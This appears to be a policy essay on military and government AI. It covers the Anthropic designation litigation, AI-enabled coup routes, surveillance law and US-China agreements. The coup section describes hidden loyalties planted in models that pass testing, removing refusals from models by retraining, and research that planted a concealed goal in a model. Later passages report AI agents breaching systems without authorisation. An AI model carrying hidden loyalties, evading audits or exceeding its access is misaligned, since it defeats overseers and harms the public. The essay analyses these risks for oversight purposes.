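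The two courts also drew different conclusions from the technical evidence. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do this, because it could not access a model once the department had installed it, or see what users asked. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new version before use. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

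Katsas considered future models because the department will want newer versions of Claude and Anthropic decides how to train them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim about tampering after installation, but that the majority found Anthropic's control over training and updates sufficient to support the designation. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to the opinion quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

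He pointed to two warning signs. Claude had refused some government users' requests, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Lin considered similar evidence weak. The refusals she examined happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had questioned.

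### Was the ban retaliation?

The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile because they concern the same officials and events. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo said that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential. The court noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety.

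The timing supports parts of both accounts. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it explicitly to the contract term, which suggests that refusing the term alone might have led to some kind of ban. But the dispute was already in the news by then. A contract disagreement also does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut off all business between Anthropic and military suppliers, and anger at the company's public stance is a more likely reason.

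Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before the ban. She ruled the designation arbitrary under the law on administrative decisions, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors. The 2010 law allows a designation only if no milder measure is reasonably available, but the record did not show which alternatives officials had considered.

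On the second designation, the D.C. Circuit accepted that officials had needed to act quickly. The majority thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, because officials had sent Anthropic their evidence on 19 March and considered its reply before confirming the ban in June. The court also accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every use of Claude. The judges doubted that the designation had stigmatised Anthropic more than an ordinary cancellation would have, because the company's reported value had since risen above $900 billion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

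### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts, because the 2018 law lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

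Her concern applies well beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The company might qualify as a supply-chain risk because it could "deny" the government a service. Officials may never use the power so broadly, but suppliers negotiating with them now have to consider that they could.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported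 the request a week later.

On 18 November the administration urged the full court to deny Anthropic a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by then. Until it changes the ruling, the ban stands despite Anthropic's victory in California, and defence contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the department. They have had less guidance on indirect uses, such as an accounting program that runs on Claude.

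### The department's case

The department's main argument is that AI companies are not democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If Anthropic may decide that a lawful operation is unacceptable, so may every other supplier. The armed forces would then have to plan around many different sets of company rules, which the companies could change.

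Restrictions may also be unclear in an emergency. Suppose a commander wants AI to control interceptors against a large missile attack, with a person watching who can stop them. Whether this is "fully autonomous" might depend on how quickly that person could react, and the commander would have no time to consult lawyers. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions, but most commanders under attack would find even this role unacceptable.

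A vendor could also build its restrictions into a model, so that the model refuses an order in combat. Joel Thayer of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because the armed forces then cannot be sure what the product will do.

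These are good reasons for the department to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons for a designation, because Anthropic had stated its limits openly and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

### The company's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human supervision. A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a buyer may not have. In a January email, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, not from doubts about the department's expertise in running operations.

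The department can reply that it tests its own weapons and can judge when a model is ready. That reply is weaker if the department lacks the staff and time to test properly, and it has recently cut its testing work. But the reliability argument would no longer apply if models became dependable enough, so it supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a lawful programme could still violate people's rights even if the models made no mistakes. If this is right, the best remedy is a new law, since a contract with one supplier does not stop the government from using a competitor's model. Until Congress passes such a law, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits available.

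The company's simplest argument is that a seller may decline a sale. A private firm doesn't normally have to help with work it considers dangerous or wrong, and the government has other suppliers. The argument is weaker if a company adds conditions after making itself hard to replace, but Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the start.

### What competitors accepted

xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the department use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the orders against Anthropic. It also accepted all lawful purposes, but said that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

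The contract excerpts that OpenAI published rely heavily on existing law and department policy. They bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. This restriction forbids less than Anthropic's limit would have, because the department's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing, even if officials later loosen them. It also says it will keep control of its safety software and run the models only in the cloud. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

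Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that lets the government use its models for "any lawful government purpose". According to press accounts, the agreement stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful government decisions. A statement of intent can still influence how officials use a model, but the company would struggle to enforce it.

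Google once set stricter limits than Anthropic. In 2018, when it left Project Maven, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. A company's leaders can drop voluntary limits like these if they change their minds.

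Employee protest influenced Google's decision in 2018, when about 4,000 staff signed a petition against Maven and some resigned. Protests have achieved less since then. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with Israel's government. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that some of them later filed for Anthropic in their personal capacities. Both companies still made agreements with the Pentagon. Customers may have had more effect. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms within days, while users were reportedly uninstalling ChatGPT in protest.

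### Leverage once replacements exist

In February 2026 the department could not immediately stop using Claude, because military software such as Maven depended on it. This dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but also gave the department a reason to find other suppliers. In September Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. By then most classified work had moved to other models. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was a leading figure in the dispute, so his claim is weak evidence about quality, but the switch shows that the department could replace a supplier in roughly the six months it had allowed.

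Anthropic had more leverage where it offered something unusual. In April, while one designation was still in force, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using it. Relations were still difficult in June, as the Commerce Department's export order showed. But on 27 October the government's purchasing agency announced a 40% discount on Claude for federal, state and local bodies. Business Today reports Anthropic's unverified claim that about 500 government organisations now use Claude. Anthropic lost its defence business but kept its two limits and its other government customers.

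An AI company can therefore keep its own models out of a military use if it can afford to lose the customer, but it can't prevent that use while a competitor will supply a similar model. If every leading developer insisted on the same limits, the department would find those limits much harder to refuse, although an agreement among competitors could break antitrust law. The department could also turn to open-weight models, such as Reflection's, whose developers have little power to enforce conditions on their use.

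## Could a national AI programme escape democratic control?

The leaders of an elected government could use AI to escape the people who now restrain them, although the systems of late 2026 would only partly allow this. Leaders depend on soldiers, officials and analysts, who can refuse an order, leak it or resign. If AI does their work, leaders no longer need their cooperation.

In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops held back, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Armed robots that obeyed orders might have kept the lawmakers out.

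Officials usually restrain governments out of public view. In March 2004 the director of the FBI and senior Justice Department lawyers prepared to resign over a secret programme that collected Americans' communications without warrants. President George W. Bush agreed to change it, more than a year before the public learned it existed.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy:

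- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- Someone who controls a model's training, such as a company's chief executive, could give it a hidden loyalty. It would pass its tests and behave normally until, for example, the army had installed it in its drones.
- A few officials or executives could keep the strongest models for themselves, and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might oppose them.

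A hidden loyalty could be especially hard to remove. If models did most of the work of training their successors, a compromised model could pass on its loyalty without further human tampering. Exclusive access would matter most during very rapid progress, when a model a few months ahead might be far more capable than anything the public can use.

All three routes assume AI that outperforms people at most of this work, and no such AI exists yet. To see how far current AI falls short, suppose a president merges the leading AI companies into one secret project during a crisis with a foreign rival and puts loyal supporters in charge. He later loses an election and wants to stay in office.

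| What the president needs | Could a government do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| A model that obeys him and rarely refuses | Yes. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train out most refusals |
| A list of the judges, officers and journalists most likely to resist, with ways to put pressure on them | Mostly. Models can search and compare the data, but they make mistakes |
| AI to replace lawyers, planners and analysts who might object | Partly. Models draft and summarise well, but do less well at long tasks that need judgement |
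| AI to break into opponents' computer systems | Partly. Models have taken over protected test networks that no security team was watching |
| Robots to hold the capital | No. Drones can attack people, but arresting lawmakers and guarding buildings for weeks takes soldiers |
| Hidden loyalties in other agencies' models that survive testing | Nobody has shown this. Researchers have planted simple hidden behaviours in experiments |

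A president who tried this today would still need many armed people to go along with him. But he could weaken his opponents without force, using the abilities in the first two rows to help pick targets for tax audits, prosecutions or blackmail. A government that did this for years might never need to send in troops.

### How a race adds to the danger

A government that fears a foreign rival has good reason to keep its best models secret, but that secrecy also hides how it uses them at home. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and only a handful of people in Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the full story only after he became president.

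Governments also use tension abroad to justify emergency powers. An American president who declares a national emergency gains access to well over 100 special powers in federal law. Congress would normally need a two-thirds majority in both houses to end the emergency against the president's wishes.

Pooling a country's chips in a single national project would concentrate power, because chips determine how much work AI can do. The project's head could use AI to do the work of thousands of analysts on one problem, while the congressional committee overseeing the project would have a few dozen staff.

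Finally, officials can accuse critics of helping the enemy. The New York Times held back its story on the Bush wiretapping programme for about a year after officials argued that publishing it would help terrorists. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying of AI that "the risk of not being first is high". He was arguing for American leadership rather than against oversight, but officials who believe any delay is dangerous will find it easy to treat an inquiry as a threat to security.

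### How AI changes surveillance

Governments have long collected more information than they could read. Suppose an agency buys phone location records for a million people and wants to know who went to a protest and whom they met there. At two hours per person, 1,000 analysts would need about a year to find out. If a model could do it for 10 cents per person (an invented price), the job would cost $100,000. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the million people, 10,000 would come under suspicion.

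American law restricts how the government obtains personal data more than how it analyses data it already has. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But agencies have bought similar records, gathered from apps, from data brokers, and have taken the view that they need no warrant to do so. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that agencies may keep on Americans' political activity, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. A contract that allows "any lawful use" of a model therefore leaves considerable room for domestic surveillance.

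In November 2026 more than two dozen civil liberties groups wrote to congressional leaders about this gap in the law. They warned that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. A bill from Republican Representative Thomas Massie would require federal law enforcement to have probable cause before looking at Americans' private digital data. The bill has been stuck in a House committee since April, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

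The groups' letter was mainly about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and can search those messages later. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains. Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced what the agencies collect.

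In April the House passed a renewal that relies on approval by FBI lawyers, monthly reviews and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but the Senate refused to take it up. Internal reviews like these depend on honest records. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, cites press reports that an undisclosed court ruling found the government had used filtering tools to search for Americans' messages without logging the searches. The FBI's director says more than 99% of its searches follow the rules, but that figure would not include unlogged searches. AI could make this problem much larger, since a model can sort through messages without anyone typing a name into a search box.

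Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) describes the lapse as a chance for Congress to close the loopholes without a deadline forcing it to renew the law unchanged. That chance will shrink as March approaches.

### What Congress knows and authorises

Congress oversees military AI mainly through the annual defence authorisation act and the budget. The act for fiscal 2026, the latest to become law, requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, and to report its findings to Congress. Earlier acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons and to report each year on the weapons it approves.

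The bills for fiscal 2027 would go further. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's bill that would write the principle into law and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the department would have to keep records of how targets were selected. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

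The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those several Democratic senators had proposed. The Pentagon's budget request proposes a two-thirds cut to the office that would have to test the weapons. The House version would add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

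Staff from both chambers were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to examine the department's contracts with private companies. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance.

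Congress has more immediate power over money. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, from $225 million to $55 billion. At a Senate hearing in May, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said its directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He expected it to change more often. The department can change the directive itself, which is an argument for putting the main limits in a statute.

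The administration also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate and bypasses the annual spending bills. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The House then adopted a budget resolution that leaves room for at most $60 billion of the $350 billion the administration wanted for defence as a whole. Congress can therefore still refuse to fund a large AI programme, provided the administration has to request the money openly.

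Lawmakers and the public find it harder to scrutinise contracts they cannot see. The Intercept asked for final contracts only, but received an OpenAI document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". According to its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then told the reporters to disregard the confirmation, and days later said the document was not final. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The contract signed on 27 February also has a section on such models, but the government redacted all of its text.

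OpenAI says that it does not give the department models with "guardrails off". Both sides maintain that the refusal clause was only a draft, and it may have been, since negotiators often propose terms that the other side rejects. But the request shows that someone in the department wanted a model that would seldom refuse. The government's own lawyer also had trouble establishing which contract was in force.

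The Super Intelligence Force (the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind) is also hard for Congress to oversee. Trump announced it on social media, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. No statute defines its powers or requires it to report to lawmakers. A president may organise his advisers this way, and without a statute the Force cannot impose rules on companies by itself. But it may recommend action under powers agencies already have, Townhall notes, and the June export order against Anthropic showed how far officials can stretch an old law. Congress can at least summon Clayton, whose post as intelligence director requires Senate confirmation.

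### China, Britain and the European Union

China's army serves the Communist Party through a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The full session of the national legislature has never rejected a government bill. Party control of the army protects the party from its generals but does little to protect anyone from the party's leader. Xi has removed many senior officers since 2023, which suggests he does not take their loyalty for granted. Armed AI that obeyed only him would make officers' loyalty less important, so other senior party members have reason to fear it too.

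Britain has stricter rules on bulk data than the United States. Its intelligence agencies generally need a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep and search large personal datasets, including ones they have bought. Parliament loosened the rules in 2024 for data in which people have little expectation of privacy. A parliamentary committee can examine the agencies' secret work, but ministers can withhold some information from it and the prime minister can remove passages from its published reports.

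The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so national parliaments must oversee them. Parliaments' powers to do this vary widely. Germany's defence ministry has long needed a parliamentary committee's approval for contracts above €25 million, which lets lawmakers question a large AI purchase before the ministry signs. British ministers do not need Parliament's approval for each contract.

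### Would existing institutions hold?

American institutions have so far constrained the government's use of AI. A federal court struck down part of the government's action against Anthropic, reporters used a transparency law to obtain copies of military contracts, and in November 2026 voters gave the opposition control of both houses of Congress. Fears that a new technology would let a government escape such limits have often proved exaggerated.

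This record is reassuring about the next few years, but it comes from a time when governments needed people to do nearly everything. Courts depend on officials to carry out their orders. If an agency ran mostly on AI that obeyed the president, a judge could order the agency to stop and find nobody inside it willing to comply.

Private control of AI is also dangerous, since voters do not choose chief executives either. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that companies, through their policies on targeting and model safeguards, now decide matters that are properly a state's responsibility. Chief executives could also secretly build loyalty to themselves into their companies' models. A coup is harder for companies because they do not command police or armies, but it would become easier if the army's weapons ran on a company's model.

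### One project or several?

A single national project would be easier to guard against foreign spies, but also easier for a few insiders to take over. Davidson and Hadshar's earlier objection to merging the Western projects was that rival companies check each other, and it applies strongly here. Competitors can test each other's models, and an engineer who resigns from one company can work for another.

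Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing a model with a hidden loyalty. If a single project supplies the armed forces, there is a 5% chance that all their AI is compromised. If five independent projects supply a fifth each, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 23%, but the chance of three or more being compromised is only about 0.1%. Those three would also have to be loyal to the same person.

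The numbers are invented, and real projects are not fully independent, because companies hire each other's staff, use the same chips and sometimes train models on each other's outputs. A plotter might also need only a fifth of the army's drones, if those drones guarded the capital.

Having several AI projects rather than one worsens the race between domestic companies and gives foreign spies more targets. Governments can reduce both problems by setting common security and testing rules for the companies, but restoring competition after a merger is difficult. Several projects are therefore the better choice, unless the companies' race becomes so reckless that common rules cannot contain it.

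### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, much as soldiers must refuse plainly illegal ones. But a model may not know enough to tell whether an order is lawful. A request for judges' home addresses, for example, could come from the office that protects them. A plotter could also divide an illegal task into parts that each look innocent, or retrain the model to comply if he controls its weights. In the United States, a supplier whose model refuses certain tasks now risks losing all its defence work, because the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the bans on Anthropic. Congress could reduce that risk by listing a few things that no government model may do, such as helping to stop an election or to defy a court order. This would also address the Pentagon's complaint that unelected companies are setting the limits.

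Audits for hidden loyalties are possible but unproven. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Auditors therefore need much deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. The planted goal affected many everyday answers, which gave the teams plenty of clues. Auditors would have far fewer clues to a loyalty that affected behaviour only during a coup.

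Davidson and colleagues also recommend giving several institutions access to frontier models, so that no leader has sole access to the best ones. Courts, inspectors general and congressional committees could use them to check the executive's legal arguments or search its records for abuses. Wider access creates more opportunities for leaks, though users would not need the model weights. Committees would also need the executive to hand over the documents they want to analyse, such as Pentagon contracts.

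Whistleblowers can reveal what official reports leave out. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks at large developers, but it cannot authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets. Staff on a classified project would normally have to take their concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, so potential whistleblowers have reason to doubt that an inspector general will protect them.

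Legal protection will also help less as AI does more of the work, because fewer people will be present to notice a crime. To preserve this check, a government could require people from different institutions to approve any change to whom a military model obeys or what it refuses to do. It could also keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most, such as guarding the legislature, even after machines can do them more cheaply.

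## Can rival states agree on limits while they compete?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI, to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military operations. These commitments don't limit what either country may build. Both governments have resisted calls to slow down, and some methods for checking a stricter agreement exist only as designs.

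### What the United States and China have agreed

| Agreement | Published text | What each side should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Separate statements by both governments | Keep the decision to use them under human control | AI that interprets warnings or advises leaders |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Separate statements by both governments | Meet and exchange views | The agenda and any result |
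| Incident channel, September 2026 | Separate statements by both governments | Set up a line of communication | What counts as an incident, and whether anyone must report it |
| Military operations, November 2026 | None | Involve a person in any major operation | What "major" and "involved" mean |

None of these is a treaty, so either government could drop them without breaking international law.

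President Biden and President Xi Jinping made the nuclear pledge in Lima, Peru. They gave up little by making it, because neither government had said it wanted machines to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. When Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he raised AI again as a subject on which the two countries could work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found it unclear how the White House had responded.

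Eleven months later the two leaders agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its term for AI of any kind, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House claimed the leaders had agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

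After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this, so the understanding rests on Bessent's word. Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985.

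Even if Xi understood the agreement as Bessent did, it would allow a great deal. An officer who approves a list of 300 targets without reading it would count as "involved", and a drone that picks its own targets in a small skirmish would not count as part of a "major" operation. The Diplomat noted that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed in 2025 because they disagreed about the terms. Until China publishes its own version, other governments should treat the Shenzhen understanding as a statement of intent.

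Trump and Xi were likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times.

### Making the incident channel work

Before the September summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel that the two countries agreed on, or what each side would tell the other.

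Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects the two countries to alert each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. Australia has reported a similar case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, would focus the channel on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

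Triolo thinks each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other of incidents and appoint technical staff to handle the messages. They have not yet even agreed on whom to call. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that most governments have no AI department, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

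A government can warn its rival only after somebody has noticed the problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent that week believing that the US government was behind the attack. A prompt admission would be embarrassing, but it would be easier to believe than one made after the victim had traced the attack. The warning channel needs no inspectors, because a government that receives a warning can check its own systems.

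Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries' relations allow. Bessent, who hoped for slightly more, expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Each side could learn from the other's methods without revealing how it builds its models, but a test for dangerous cyber abilities could also show a rival's hackers what to aim for.

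### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but several of the states best able to build them do not. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil and six other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations but did not get consensus.

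The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement". The convention's members had held discussions for more than ten years without agreeing to draft anything of the kind. But no state has to change its weapons in the meantime, and the result may be only voluntary guidance.

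The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not ordered treaty negotiations at once (ICRC, 2026). It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued for human control at the UN Security Council on 24 November (ICRC, 2026). In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

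Those states could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. China's position on autonomous weapons is ambiguous. It has supported a ban since 2018, but its 2022 proposal defined the banned weapons so narrowly that armies are unlikely to want them. One of the criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

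Summits on the military use of AI have produced voluntary declarations, but the two leading powers no longer endorse them. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both declined.

### Proposals to slow down

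In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which set out a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues list the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, among the signatories. They also cite the institute's finding that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute had an interest in that answer because it campaigns for the ban, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding.

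In a July 2026 letter, industry employees called for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

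Amodei's proposal is less restrictive than a ban, since companies would keep building more capable models at an agreed pace. It is also easier to start, because a company can admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors or the Chinese government. The other two steps depend on rivals, and Amodei's company has said it would not pause alone without a significant lead.

More support came in November, when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are, according to VOA. He called for researchers to leave their "default path" but did not propose a ban. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and demanded an urgent pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

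### The refusals

Trump rejected a slowdown immediately after his September summit with Xi. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and he meant to keep that lead (CBS News). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The administration has also asked the G20 countries not to govern AI.

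ABP Live reports that Xi, like Trump, resisted calls from parts of the American technology sector to slow AI development. A country that is behind has a reason to refuse, since a freeze would preserve its rival's lead.

Trump objects mainly to slowing down and to international bodies, and less to rules themselves. In November he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he did not say which ones. That same week his administration tightened its chip controls and restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. Bessent maintained that the Shenzhen understanding was unrelated to this competition. He may be right, because a promise about who orders an attack does not require either side to give up any chips or models.

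### How a state could check its rival

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promise. Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technological advances, though some would need large investments in new equipment.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without letting the other check it. They could each verify the other's compliance in four steps.

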